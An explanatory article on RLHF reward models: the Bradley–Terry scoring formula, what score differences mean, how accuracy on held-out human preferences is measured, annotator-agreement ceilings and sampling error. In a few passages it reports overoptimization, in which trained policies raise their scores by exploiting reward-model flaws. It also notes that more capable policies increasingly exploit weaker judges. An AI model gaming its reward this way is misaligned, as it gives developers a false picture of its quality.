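# Reward models in RLHF: how well they predict human preferences, how their calibration depends on training data, and why their scores cannot be compared directly

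## What is a reward model, and what does its score mean?

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains an AI system using people's judgments of its outputs. Developers apply it mainly to large language models, the systems behind chatbots, after these have learned to continue text and follow instructions. RLHF uses a reward model, a neural network that takes a prompt and a response and returns a single number, the score, that predicts how people would judge the response. The language model being trained, called the policy, writes responses. The reward model scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the policy to make high-scoring kinds of response more likely.

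RLHF exists because some goals are hard to specify. Nobody has a formula for a helpful answer, but most people who see two answers can pick the one they like better. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026) traces the method to control problems, where researchers asked whether basic preference signals alone could guide a system through a hard task. Researchers later applied it to summarization and instruction-following, and ChatGPT made it famous. Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) at the AI company Anthropic gave one of the most detailed early accounts in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. They expected human feedback to help most where people's intuitions are easy to elicit but difficult to formalize.

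Reinforcement learning produces too many responses for people to score themselves, so a reward model trained on a much smaller number of human choices scores them instead. People also can't rate the responses in advance, because each adjustment changes what the policy writes. Bai and colleagues collected about 160,000 human comparisons over their whole project. For reinforcement learning they used about 500,000 prompts, most of them written by a language model, and each response to each prompt needed a score.

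### From comparisons to a score

Reward models are trained on preference pairs. Each pair consists of two responses to the same prompt, with a label for the one a person preferred. Bai and colleagues had crowdworkers, people paid to do small tasks online, hold open-ended conversations with language models. At each turn, the worker saw two responses and chose the more helpful and honest one. For a separate dataset, the workers tried to provoke bad behaviour and chose the more harmful response. A typical conversation yielded about four comparisons.

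To build the reward model, developers usually take an existing language model and add a small linear layer. As Lambert describes it, this layer converts the network's internal state at the end of the response into one number. That number means nothing at first. Training gives it meaning through the Bradley–Terry model, a formula from 1952 that statisticians have long used to rank sports teams from the results of their matches. Applied to responses, it reads:

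$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,y_1)}}{e^{r(x,y_1)} + e^{r(x,y_2)}} = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

Here $x$ is the prompt, $y_1$ and $y_2$ are the two responses, and $r(x,y)$ is the score of response $y$ to prompt $x$. The left-hand side is the probability that a person prefers $y_1$ to $y_2$. The logistic function $\sigma$ turns any number into a probability. The probability depends only on the difference between the two scores, which equals the log-odds of the preference, $\ln(p/(1-p))$, where $p$ is the predicted probability.

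Training adjusts the network's parameters, written $\theta$, to make the observed choices as probable as possible. For one preference pair, with chosen response $y_c$ and rejected response $y_r$, the quantity to minimize is the loss

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = -\ln \sigma\big(r_\theta(x,y_c) - r_\theta(x,y_r)\big)$$

and developers average it over the dataset. Lambert notes that they commonly pass through the data only once, to keep the network from fitting the training examples too closely.

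Suppose a reward model gives one response a score of 1.3 and another a score of 0.2. The difference is 1.1, and $\sigma(1.1) = 1/(1+e^{-1.1}) \approx 0.75$, so the model predicts that 75% of judgments will favour the first response. The loss is $-\ln 0.75 \approx 0.29$ if the human labeller chose the first response, and $-\ln 0.25 \approx 1.39$ if they chose the second.

The same example shows why score differences should settle at log-odds. When a label agrees with the prediction, the loss pushes the gap wider with a force of $1-p$, here 0.25, and when it disagrees, the loss pushes the gap narrower with a force of $p$, here 0.75. If three people in four do prefer the first response, three pushes of 0.25 cancel one of 0.75 and the gap stays where it is. With any other split, training would move the gap toward the log-odds of the true rate. This assumes that the network has enough data and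 flexibility to get there.

### Raising the score

With a reward model in hand, developers can train the policy against it. The usual objective has two parts:

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{x \sim D,\; y \sim \pi(\cdot \mid x)}\big[r_\theta(x,y)\big] \;-\; \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_0)$$

The first part is the average score when prompts $x$ come from a collection $D$ and the policy $\pi$ generates the responses $y$. The second is a penalty for moving away from $\pi_0$, the policy before this stage of training. The KL divergence $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ is the average of $\ln\big(\pi(y \mid x)/\pi_0(y \mid x)\big)$ over responses that $\pi$ generates. A response that has become ten times as likely contributes $\ln 10$, about 2.3. The coefficient $\beta$ sets how large the penalty is for a given divergence.

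The effect of the penalty varies a good deal. Bai and colleagues set the coefficient at 0.001 and their KL divergence typically stayed below 100, so the penalty usually took less than 0.1 off the score, and they suspected that they could have done without it. The same objective can also be used without a reward model. *SWE-Critix* (2026) uses it to train a model that judges whether a coding agent's work will pass its tests, and replaces $r_\theta$ with a fixed rule that gives plus one for a correct verdict and minus one for anything else.

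Best-of-n is a simpler way to use the scores. The policy generates $n$ responses to a prompt, the reward model scores them, and the developer keeps the one with the highest score. The policy doesn't change, but each response kept requires the computation of generating $n$. Bai and colleagues mostly used $n = 16$ when they used this method to collect more comparisons. Developers still use it to make training data. NVIDIA's report *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026) describes sampling several replies from another company's model and keeping the one that a reward model ranked highest.

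Best-of-n needs only the order of the scores. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (Sun, Shen and Ton, 2024) builds on this to argue that a reward model need only rank responses correctly, so the Bradley–Terry formula is one option among several. But the KL-penalized objective needs more than a correct ranking, because it averages the scores and weighs the average against a penalty. Doubling every score preserves the order but has the same effect as halving $\beta$, and a transformation that stretches high scores more than low ones can change which policy is best under the objective.

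### What a difference in scores tells us

Some readers will find score differences easier to grasp as Elo points, the units of chess ratings. In the Elo system a player rated $E$ points above an opponent has an expected win rate of $1/(1+10^{-E/400})$. The Bradley–Terry formula gives $1/(1+e^{-\Delta})$ for a score difference $\Delta$. The two agree when $10^{-E/400} = e^{-\Delta}$, and taking logarithms of both sides gives

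$$E = \frac{400}{\ln 10}\,\Delta \approx 173.7\,\Delta$$

Bai and colleagues use this factor of 174 to convert between score differences and Elo points. The difference of 1.1 in the example is about 191 Elo points.

| Score difference | Predicted preference for the higher-scoring response | Elo points | Loss if the human agrees | Loss if the human disagrees |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 0 | 0.69 | 0.69 |
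| 0.5 | 62% | 87 | 0.47 | 0.97 |
| 1.1 | 75% | 191 | 0.29 | 1.39 |
| 2.2 | 90% | 382 | 0.11 | 2.31 |
| 3.0 | 95% | 521 | 0.05 | 3.05 |

All of these columns describe how often people prefer one response to another, not how much better it is. Suppose two recipes are identical except that one contains a spelling mistake. If 98% of people pick the clean copy, the right score difference is 3.9. Now suppose one of two answers to a medical question gives a dangerous dose. If only three judges in four pick the safe answer because the rest miss the error, the right difference is 1.1. The difference is smaller for the medical answers, even though that choice matters far more to anyone who follows the advice.

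Information about the strength of a preference is often available. The interface that Bai and colleagues built let workers state how strongly they preferred a response, but the team dropped the comparisons at the weakest setting and treated the rest as equal. According to Lambert, Meta used preference strength in its Llama 2 models by subtracting a margin from the score difference inside the loss, with a larger margin for stronger preferences. Meta removed the margin in Llama 3 after seeing diminishing benefits. A reward model trained with a margin also learns score gaps that are wider than the log-odds, so the conversion to percentages no longer holds as written.

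Reinforcement learning nevertheless treats the score, which is in units of log-odds, as a measure of benefit. It favors a change that lowers the score by 1 on one prompt if the same change raises it by 1.1 on another. Bai and colleagues write that there is "no good reason" to use the score directly as the reward, that they did so for simplicity and because earlier work had, and that penalizing bad responses more heavily might improve the policy's worst outputs.

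A reward model's score has no meaning on its own, because adding the same constant to every score changes none of the model's predictions. A response that scores −2 may be excellent. Bai and colleagues therefore used differences between scores to test their reward model for gender bias. They scored sentences that paired 76 occupations with matched terms such as "mother" and "father", and compared the differences across genders with those between terms for the same gender. The differences within a gender were at least as large, so they concluded that the model showed no substantial bias.

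### What the formula assumes about people

Sun and colleagues give one set of conditions under which the Bradley–Terry formula correctly describes human judges. They assume that each response to a given prompt has one fixed value. A judge drawn at random from a population perceives that value with a personal bias and picks the response that looks better. The difference between a judge's biases for the two responses follows the logistic distribution, a bell-shaped curve with slightly heavier tails than the normal distribution. Under these conditions, the 25% of judges who choose the lower-scoring response in the example do so because their biases outweigh a real gap of 1.1.

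The logistic curve is used largely for convenience. If the difference between the biases follows a normal distribution instead, the result is Thurstone's 1927 model, in which a 75% preference corresponds to a gap of 0.67. If the two models are rescaled to agree at 75%, they stay close for most pairs. The choice of curve matters mainly for lopsided pairs. For example, when Bradley–Terry gives 99%, Thurstone's model gives about 99.8%.

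It is a bigger assumption that one number is enough. Oprea and Bâra (2026), in *Preference learning in shades of gray*, point out that a person comparing two responses weighs correctness, safety, politeness and clarity together, but the label records only which response won. A model trained on such labels may learn to reward a superficial feature that tends to accompany winning, such as length. Bai and colleagues found a severe form of this problem when reward models they trained mainly on helpfulness did much worse than chance on harmlessness comparisons, and vice versa, so each tended to rank the other kind of pair backwards. Training on a mixture of the two largely fixed this, but the mixed model still has to express both qualities on a single scale.

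The formula also requires preferences to be consistent. Because log-odds add along a chain of comparisons, if people prefer A to B 75% of the time and B to C 75% of the time, the formula predicts that they will prefer A to C 90% of the time. Real preferences can instead form a cycle, which no set of scores can reproduce. For example, someone might prefer A to B for its detail and B to C for its tone, but choose C over A after noticing an error in A when the two are side by side.

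A standard reward model also treats all judges as a single population. If half of them always prefer the longer of two answers and the other half always prefer the shorter, the correct score difference is zero, the same as if no judge had a preference. Oprea and Bâra describe real disagreements of this sort, between annotators who value strict refusals of unsafe requests and others who prefer a helpful redirection. The model averages over these groups, and the average depends on how many annotators from each group labelled the data.

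Sun and colleagues contrast reward modelling with Chatbot Arena, a public site where visitors vote between rival chatbots. The 130 models there had on average more than 26,000 matches each, whereas a response in a preference dataset typically appears in one comparison. So nobody has measured the 75% in the example for that particular pair. The network estimates it from other prompts and responses with similar internal representations. Calibration needs testing because these estimates may not match the rates at which people actually choose.

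### A proxy for whom?

A reward model predicts the choices of the people who labelled its training data, under the instructions they had and in the time they were willing to spend. This is narrower than the "human preferences" it is often said to represent. When Bai and colleagues first reviewed their workforce, they found roughly 20 crowdworkers had produced about 80% of the data. They had selected workers mainly for the quality of their writing and conversation, without checking whether their labels agreed with anyone else's. They later found that Anthropic's own researchers agreed with the workers only about 63% of the time, compared with 50% expected by chance. On a sample of about 320 comparisons, the largest reward model agreed with the researchers slightly more often than the crowdworkers did.

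The labellers are in turn a proxy for the users of the finished system. Bai and colleagues state that their scores predict users' choices provided that the crowdworkers represent those users well. A few dozen Americans fluent in English, working through two freelance platforms, may or may not represent users who ask a chatbot about tax law in Tamil, for example.

Even a reward model that agreed perfectly with users would predict what people choose, which is not always what is good for them. Bai and colleagues told their crowdworkers that lying is not helpful but did not expect them to check facts, and the crowdworkers often preferred responses with links to web pages that did not exist. The reward model learned the same weakness. In one test comparison, a user asks how American presidential elections work. The reward model scored a fluent but wrong explanation, which stated for instance that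 there are 270 electors in all when there are 538, far higher than an admission of not knowing the answer. Bai and colleagues suggest that human-written test examples like this one were unlike the model-written text used in training. That may well explain the size of the error, but one would expect an error in this direction when the people labeling the data reward a confident tone and do not look things up.

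Flaws in a reward model do more harm when a policy is trained against it, because the policy can raise its score by exploiting those flaws as easily as by actually improving. Researchers call this problem overoptimization.

### Reward models in 2025 and 2026

The models described so far are scalar reward models, which take in text and output a single number with no explanation. The main alternative is a generative reward model, a language model that writes out its reasoning before it gives a verdict. In NVIDIA's *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026), the generative reward model receives a conversation and two candidate responses, reasons through the strengths and weaknesses of each, then scores each response for helpfulness and ranks the pair.

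Lambert, in a version of his book dated November 2026, still calls the Bradley–Terry scalar model the most common type, and writes that generative models tend to score lower on reward-model benchmarks. Recent reports from two laboratories, however, favor generative models. DeepSeek states in *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) that it no longer uses scalar reward models in post-training. For tasks that are hard to verify, the policy acts as the judge, using written grading criteria, and reinforcement learning improves both its judging and its answers. DeepSeek says that this needs only a minimal set of human annotations. NVIDIA's *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025) cites several studies to argue that generative models generalize better than Bradley–Terry ones and so reduce the risk that a policy will exploit them.

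Size may explain part of the disagreement. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) compared scalar and generative reward models on a set of benchmarks and found scalar models ahead at 7 to 8 billion parameters. Scalar models improved only marginally when scaled up to 70 billion, while generative ones improved substantially between 7 and 32 billion. NVIDIA's generative reward model for Nemotron 3 Nano started from a 235-billion-parameter model. The reports from these two developers don't show what other laboratories use.

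The change of type has removed neither the need for human comparisons nor the danger of exploitation. NVIDIA trained the Nemotron 3 Nano reward model on human preference data, including votes from a public chatbot arena. *Nemotron 3 Ultra* reports that larger and more capable policies increasingly exploit weaknesses in the reward model, especially a smaller or weaker one, and that reasoning helps but leaves substantial failures. NVIDIA responded by building a new judge from the Ultra model. The judge can also take written principles as input, so developers can change its criteria between rounds of training without retraining the judge.

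All this takes computing time. *Efficient Resource-Shiftable RL Post-training with Generative Rewards* (2026) observes that a judge that reasons before scoring adds a third heavy workload to training, alongside writing the responses and updating the policy. One of its test set-ups pairs a 7-billion-parameter policy with a 30-billion-parameter judge. Comparing responses in pairs adds more computation. Nemotron-Cascade 2 compares every pair of responses to a prompt, which for 16 responses would mean 120 comparisons, while a scalar model would need only 16 scores.

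The scores also have a different meaning. The Nemotron 3 Nano judge rates each response from 1 to 5 and the pair from 1 to 6. A one-point gap on the five-point scale is a difference in grades, not in log-odds, so it doesn't imply that 73% of people would prefer the higher-graded response. Reading the gap as a preference rate would require checking how often people choose the response with the higher grade.

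When a task has a checkable answer, laboratories skip predicting preferences. DeepSeek uses simple rules and test cases, and NVIDIA's software engineering training runs hidden tests on the policy's code and gives a pass-or-fail reward. Rubrics fall between these checks and an overall judgment of quality. A rubric lists criteria for a good response to a particular prompt, and a judge marks each one separately. In the main baseline of *Small Language Models as Judges for Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026), an 8-billion-parameter model answers yes or no for each criterion, and a weighted total of the answers becomes the reward. A variant that uses less compute replaces the written answer with a small classifier, which uses the judge's internal state to estimate the probability that the response meets the criterion.

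Someone still has to decide what goes into the rubric, and human comparisons can guide that choice. *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (2026) trains a model to write rubrics for research reports. Part of the model's reward depends on whether its rubric ranks the report that people preferred above the one they rejected. Another part comes from a language model's rating of the rubric's quality. Only the first part is based directly on human judgments of reports.

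## How is accuracy measured against human preferences kept out of training?

A large network can memorize its training comparisons, so a good fit to them is weak evidence that it predicts people's choices. Developers therefore set some preference pairs aside before training, as held-out data. Afterwards they count how often the reward model gives the higher score to the response that the person preferred. That share is the model's accuracy. Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Why Is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, define it for a test set $S$ as

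$$\mathrm{acc}_S(r) = \frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{(x,\,y_c,\,y_r)\in S}\Big(\mathbb{1}\big[r(x,y_c) > r(x,y_r)\big] + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathbb{1}\big[r(x,y_c) = r(x,y_r)\big]\Big)$$

Here $|S|$ is the number of pairs, and $\mathbb{1}[\cdot]$ equals 1 when the condition in the brackets holds and 0 otherwise. The second term gives half credit when the two scores are equal. If a model ranks six pairs out of ten correctly, three incorrectly, and ties on one, its accuracy is 65%. The half credit means that a model that gave every response the same score would get 50%, the same as random guessing, rather than 0%. Ties are rare for a scalar model, whose scores run to many digits, but a generative judge that grades responses from 1 to 5 will produce them often.

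Accuracy measures only whether the reward model gives the higher score to the response people preferred. Correct predictions made with 51% and 99% confidence count the same, so over-confidence has to be measured separately, by checking calibration.

### What the test pairs have in common with the training pairs

The easiest test uses comparisons held out at random. Bai and colleagues trained on 95% of their comparisons and tested on the other 5%. Both parts come from the same workers and policies and cover the same kinds of requests, so the result shows how well the model has learned the preferences in that one dataset.

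A random split can also overstate the model's accuracy, because pairs are often related. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI trained the reward model for InstructGPT. Labellers ranked between four and nine responses to each prompt. A ranking of nine yields 36 pairs, and each response appears in eight of them. When the team shuffled all the pairs into one dataset, the reward model overfitted in a single pass, so they kept all the pairs from a prompt together in one training step. In a random test split, the same overlap would let a model trained on "A beats C" and "C beats B" easily predict that A beats B.

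Holding out whole prompts removes this leak. But one customer may send hundreds of nearly identical requests, and some would land on each side of the split. Ouyang and colleagues evaluated their policies only on prompts from customers who had supplied none of the training data.

A harder test uses labellers whose choices were kept out of training. Ouyang and colleagues divided their labellers into five groups, trained reward models on the choices of four groups and tested them on the fifth, rotating until each group had been left out once. Accuracy was 69.6 ± 0.9% on the group left out, compared with 72.4 ± 0.4% on the labellers whose data the models had trained on. This small drop of 2.8 points suggests that the models had mostly learned preferences the labellers shared. But the labellers all belonged to a team of about 40 contractors who had passed the same screening test, followed the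 same instructions and asked the researchers questions in a shared chat room. The drop would probably be larger for people hired and instructed by someone else.

The responses can change as well as the people. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes how a reward model learns from the starting policy's responses but then has to score those of a policy that moves further away with each update. Meta encountered this problem while developing its Llama 2 chat models. Touvron, Martin and colleagues (2023) warn in *Llama 2* that accuracy "can quickly degrade" on a new policy's responses, and Meta collected new comparisons from its latest models before each round of training.

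Bai and colleagues tested one reward model on three generations of responses. Its accuracy was 74% on pairs that came mostly from their initial model, 70% on pairs from best-of-n sampling, and 67% on pairs from policies trained with RLHF. The reward model had trained on all three kinds of data, so the decline is not clear evidence of distribution shift. Bai and colleagues attribute it to the responses getting better and therefore harder to tell apart. In a related analysis, they kept only pairs in which both responses scored above a threshold, and accuracy fell as they raised it. They point out that subtle differences take more skill to judge, that the training data contained few excellent responses, and that two responses chosen for their high scores will have similar scores. The shortage of examples may also have contributed to the 67% result, since the RLHF policies supplied only 22,000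 of the comparisons, while best-of-n sampling supplied 54,000. Isolating the effect of distribution shift would require testing two reward models on the same new pairs, one trained with the newer responses and one without.

Another test changes a response's wording but keeps its meaning. Razin and colleagues trained reward models on UltraFeedback, a dataset labeled by GPT-4 rather than by people, and then tested them on paraphrased or translated responses. They compared standard reward models with "implicit" ones, which have no scoring layer and calculate a score from the probability that a language model assigns to the response. The standard models were usually more accurate on the reworded responses, but the implicit models did as well or better on mathematics and code. So which of two reward models is more accurate may depend on the kind of new data they are tested on.

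### Other organizations' datasets

Meta trained two reward models for Llama 2, one for helpfulness and one for safety, and tested both on its own held-out comparisons and on public datasets. Touvron and colleagues also tested two reward models from outside Meta, along with GPT-4, which they asked to choose the better of two answers. The table gives accuracy in percent.

| Reward model | Meta Helpfulness | Meta Safety | Anthropic Helpful | Anthropic Harmless | Stanford Human Preferences |
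|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meta, helpfulness | 63.2 | 62.8 | 72.0 | 71.0 | 80.0 |
| Meta, safety | 56.2 | 64.5 | 55.4 | 74.7 | 65.2 |
| SteamSHP-XL | 52.8 | 43.8 | 66.8 | 34.2 | 75.7 |
| Open Assistant | 53.8 | 53.4 | 67.7 | 68.4 | 55.0 |
| GPT-4 | 58.6 | 58.1 | – | – | – |

On Meta's own data, each Meta reward model was most accurate on the quality it was trained to score, reaching 63.2% for helpfulness and 64.5% for safety. The helpfulness model came within two points of the safety model on safety pairs, but the safety model was seven points behind on helpfulness pairs.

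The helpfulness model's best result, 80.0%, is on a Stanford dataset drawn from online forums, and its result on Meta's own helpfulness pairs is almost 17 points lower. The forum pairs are probably easier to predict. Accuracy can therefore be compared within a column of the table, where every model is tested on the same pairs, but much less reliably across a row.

Meta's models were also trained on the public datasets, so their results there don't show how well they predict unfamiliar preferences. The outside models' results are more informative. SteamSHP-XL, from the group that made the Stanford dataset, scored 75.7% on that dataset but 34.2%, well below chance, on Anthropic's harmlessness pairs. Bai and colleagues' helpfulness models also scored below chance on harmlessness.

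The study in *When In-Distribution Gains Fail* (Le, Cao and colleagues, 2026) can show how much of such a loss comes from the change of dataset and how much from poor training labels. It tests weak-to-strong training, in which a small model labels the data for a larger one. Researchers study this as a stand-in for a future in which people supervise AI systems more capable than themselves. The team used six preference datasets, three about helpfulness and three about harmlessness. For each one, they trained a small reward model on half of the training data with the original labels, had it relabel the other half, and trained a model of about 8 billion parameters on the relabeled half. For comparison, they trained another model of the larger size on the original labels. They then tested every model on held-out pairs from its own dataset and from the other two in the same category, without training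 it on any examples from those two. They did this with both Llama and Qwen models and averaged the results over three runs.

These are the results, in percent, for the larger Llama model with the original labels on the helpfulness datasets. The bottom row is the share of pairs in each dataset in which the preferred response is longer.

| Trained on | Tested on HelpSteer3 | Tested on Anthropic Helpful | Tested on UltraFeedback |
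|---|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer3 | 79.3 | 61.0 | 73.5 |
| Anthropic Helpful | 67.8 | 72.6 | 71.5 |
| UltraFeedback | 71.3 | 64.7 | 77.3 |
| Nothing (always pick the longer response) | 56 | 59 | 56 |

The model trained on HelpSteer3, a dataset from NVIDIA, is 79.3% accurate on held-out HelpSteer3 pairs but only 61.0% accurate on Anthropic's pairs, which is hardly better than always choosing the longer response. About 12 points of this 18-point drop come from training on a different dataset, since even a model trained on Anthropic's data reaches only 72.6% on Anthropic's pairs.

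Le and colleagues make this comparison across all six datasets and both families and find an average loss of 5.2 points. In their full results, the average loss is 8.4 points for helpfulness and only 2.0 for harmlessness. In some harmlessness cases, accuracy did not fall. On the PKU-SafeRLHF dataset, the Llama model trained on a different dataset, RAIL, scored 96.5%, compared with 89.3% for the one trained on PKU-SafeRLHF itself.

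Replacing the original labels with the small model's labels reduced accuracy on the unfamiliar datasets by only another 0.2 to 2.8 points, depending on the training method. The reduction was smallest with the team's own method, which penalizes the larger model when its internal representations move too far from where they started. So most of the drop in accuracy came from the change of dataset, and better labels for the old dataset would not have prevented it.

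Testing only on pairs from the training dataset could even hide a drop in accuracy on other data. A Qwen model that the team trained on HelpSteer3 with their method scored slightly higher than its small teacher on HelpSteer3 pairs (76.1% vs. 75.7%) but lower on Anthropic Helpful (56.8% vs. 59.4%).

Le and colleagues can't tell which difference between the datasets lowered accuracy, because several things vary at once. HelpSteer3's preferred responses average 389 tokens (a token is a word or part of one), compared with 56 in Anthropic Helpful. The labels come from a single worker's choice in Anthropic's data, several annotators' grades in HelpSteer3, and GPT-4's ratings in UltraFeedback, so accuracy on UltraFeedback, strictly speaking, measures agreement with GPT-4.

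### Clear preferences and near-ties

Meta asked its annotators how strongly they preferred the response they chose, which let Touvron and colleagues break accuracy down by strength of preference. The figures are again percentages.

| Reward model and test set | Significantly better | Better | Slightly better | Negligibly better or unsure | All pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety model, safety pairs | 94.3 | 76.3 | 65.7 | 55.3 | 64.5 |
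| Helpfulness model, helpfulness pairs | 80.7 | 67.5 | 60.9 | 54.7 | 63.2 |

The safety model's overall accuracy is 64.5%, but it gets 94.3% of the clearest cases right and does little better than guessing on the near-ties. The overall figure therefore depends heavily on how common each kind of pair is. If the four kinds were equally common, it would be 72.9%. The actual figure is about eight points lower, so the weaker preferences must make up most of the test set.

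Dropping the near-ties therefore raises the accuracy reported for the same model. Many teams drop them, including Bai and colleagues, which is one reason not to read that team's 74% as an improvement on Meta's 63.2%.

Filtering can go further. In *HelpSteer3-Preference*, Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) describe how NVIDIA collected three to five judgments of each pair, on a scale from −3 (the first response is much better) to 3 (the second is much better). For each pair, NVIDIA kept the three judgments closest to one another and discarded the pair if those three differed by more than two points. It then averaged the three judgments for each remaining pair and left pairs whose average rounded to zero out of reward-model training. Agreement between annotators was then 0.89, on a scale where 1 is perfect. Wang and colleagues attribute this partly to the filtering and partly to strict recruitment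 and quality control. The filtering makes the training data cleaner, but a test on the remaining pairs leaves out those that annotators disagreed about most.

A strong preference from one person doesn't guarantee that others will share it. *Uncertainty-Normalized Margins for Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) tested this on HelpSteer3 by hiding one annotator's judgment at a time. When the other annotators all leaned the same way, the hidden annotator agreed with them 3.65 percentage points more often if they leaned strongly than if they leaned weakly. This difference is reliable but small next to the 26 to 39 points between the ends of Meta's table. The comparison isn't quite fair, since NVIDIA had already removed outlying judgments and the test skipped pairs on which the other annotators were split. Still, in Meta's data the same person supplied both the choice and its strength, so a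 rating of "significantly better" may partly reflect personal taste.

Touvron and colleagues argue that accuracy on the distinct pairs matters most for improving the chat model. This seems right while the chat model still makes obvious mistakes. Once most of its responses are good, more of the responses that the reward model has to compare will be close in quality.

### The ceiling set by disagreement

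Even a perfect reward model would not reach 100% accuracy, because people disagree and some labels are close to chance. Ouyang and colleagues found that their training labellers agreed with one another 72.6% of the time, and cited 73% agreement among researchers on an earlier summarization project.

Suppose that two labellers agree 73% of the time. Assume that most people would prefer one particular response in each pair, and that every label independently picks that response with the same probability $q$. Two labels agree when both pick it or both miss it, so the agreement rate $a$ is

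$$a = q^2 + (1-q)^2, \qquad\text{which gives}\qquad q = \frac{1+\sqrt{2a-1}}{2}$$

With $a = 0.73$, the square root is $\sqrt{0.46} \approx 0.678$ and $q \approx 0.84$. A perfect model always favors the response that most people prefer, so it matches a single label 84% of the time. This is higher than 73% because the label is still noisy but the model's choice is not.

Assuming that every label is equally noisy probably puts the ceiling on a model's accuracy too high. If everyone agrees on 46% of the pairs and the other 54% are pure toss-ups, two labellers still agree 73% of the time, on all of the clear pairs and half of the toss-ups. A perfect model matches the labels on the same share of pairs, so its ceiling is 73%. Real data should lie between these two cases. For example, if labels pick the favored response 95% of the time on half of the pairs and about 67% of the time on the rest,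 agreement is again 73% and the ceiling is 81%.

These two extremes are the limits in general. Let $d = 2q-1$ measure how lopsided a pair is, from 0 for a toss-up to 1 for unanimity. If the agreement rate is $a$, the average of $d^2$ is $2a-1$, and the ceiling is $(1 + \text{average of } d)/2$. The average of $d$ is at least the average of $d^2$ and at most the square root of that average, so the ceiling lies between the agreement rate and the value from the formula.

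Agreement varies a good deal with the task and the people. *STATe-of-Thoughts* (2026) reports 56% agreement when people judged which of two arguments was more persuasive. *TaP* (2025) found that human annotators agreed on close to 80% of 300 pairs, and cites 60–75% for earlier work. The table shows what some of these rates imply.

| Labels compared | Agreement, and lowest possible ceiling | Ceiling if all pairs are equally noisy |
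|---|---|---|
| People judging persuasiveness (*STATe-of-Thoughts*) | 56% | 67% |
| Researchers and crowdworkers (Bai and colleagues) | 63% | 75% |
| InstructGPT's training labellers (Ouyang and colleagues) | 72.6% | 84% |
| InstructGPT's separately hired labellers (Ouyang and colleagues) | 77.3% | 87% |

InstructGPT's reward models predicted the choices of the labellers they had trained on with 72.4% accuracy, almost exactly the rate at which those labellers agreed with each other. The agreement rate alone doesn't show whether the models could have done better; there may have been 11 points of room for improvement or none. Collecting many labels for each pair would help by showing which pairs divide labellers about evenly.

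The 63% from Bai and colleagues is harder to interpret because it comes from comparing two different groups, researchers and crowdworkers. The calculation treats all disagreement as noise around a shared preference. If the researchers checked facts and the crowdworkers didn't, some of their disagreement was systematic, and a model could learn to predict the crowdworkers with more than 75% accuracy. The sample of about 320 comparisons also seems to have been unusually hard, since the reward model's accuracy on it was several points lower than on the full test set.

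Testing against a majority vote can raise the ceiling on measured accuracy. If each label picks the favored response 84% of the time, the majority of three labels picks it 93% of the time, so a perfect model would score 93% instead of 84%. This works only when there is a real preference that individual labels capture imperfectly. If each label is equally likely to pick either response, the majority is too.

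Majority labels also make some results look superhuman, because the majority is easier to predict than an individual. In *STATe-of-Thoughts*, a language model acting as judge matched the human majority on 72% of pairs, while two people agreed on only 56%. A fairer comparison removes one person and checks whether the model or that person agrees more often with everyone else. The model still did at least as well as the person in 84% of these comparisons.

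*TASTE* (2026), a dataset of professional judgments about AI-generated graphic design, has five raters for each pair and proposes two ceilings on model accuracy. One is the average share of raters who voted with the majority, 74.1%. This slightly overstates how well individual raters predict the majority, because each rater's own vote helps form it. In a 3–2 split, removing one rater from the majority leaves the other four tied. A good model can also exceed this ceiling. The other ceiling gives a model full credit on pairs that split 4–1 or 5–0 and half credit on those that split 3–2, so *TASTE* treats any accuracy above 78% as suspect, probably a sign that test data leaked into training. But the public may not be evenly divided on a pair that splits 3–2. If 70% of people prefer one design, a panel that splits 3–2 will side with them 70% of the time, and a model could legitimately earn more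 than half credit.

### Sampling error

A test set is a sample, so part of any accuracy figure is luck. For $n$ independent pairs and accuracy $p$, the standard error is $\sqrt{p(1-p)/n}$. An accuracy of 63.2% on 1,000 pairs has a standard error of

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.632 \times 0.368}{1000}} \approx 0.015$$

or 1.5 percentage points, which puts the 95% confidence interval at roughly 60% to 66%. Halving the error takes four times as many pairs. Meta held out 1,000 pairs from each batch of annotations and pooled them, so the errors on its full test sets are smaller than this.

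Testing two reward models on the same pairs measures the difference in their accuracy more precisely than their separate standard errors suggest. If the models agree on 800 of 1,000 pairs, only the other 200 affect the difference, and its standard error is about 1.4 percentage points. With two independent samples of 1,000 pairs, it would be about 2.2.

Recent tests are often much smaller. *DualEval* (2026) compared a proprietary reward model with a public one on chatbot arena votes, keeping only the pairs with a clear winner. The proprietary model matched the human vote on 73.9% of 195 coding pairs, compared with 57.3% for the public model, and on 71.5% of 200 miscellaneous pairs, compared with 65.5%. *DualEval* concludes that the proprietary model is substantially closer to human preferences in every domain. The lead on coding pairs is easily large enough to support this. The six-point lead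 on miscellaneous pairs is only about 1.3 standard errors if one treats the two results as independent, so it could easily be chance unless the models gave the same verdict on most of the pairs.

The formula also assumes that the pairs are independent, but pairs drawn from the same ranking are related. Twenty-eight prompts with nine ranked responses each would yield 1,008 pairs. If the model's errors were unrelated to the prompt, the standard error at 63.2% accuracy would be 1.5 percentage points. If they depended entirely on the prompt, there would effectively be only 28 observations, and the standard error would be about 9 points. The remedy is to treat each prompt as one unit when estimating the error, as *Uncertainty-Normalized Margins for Direct Preference Optimization* does for its agreement figures.

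## How is a reward model's calibration measured?

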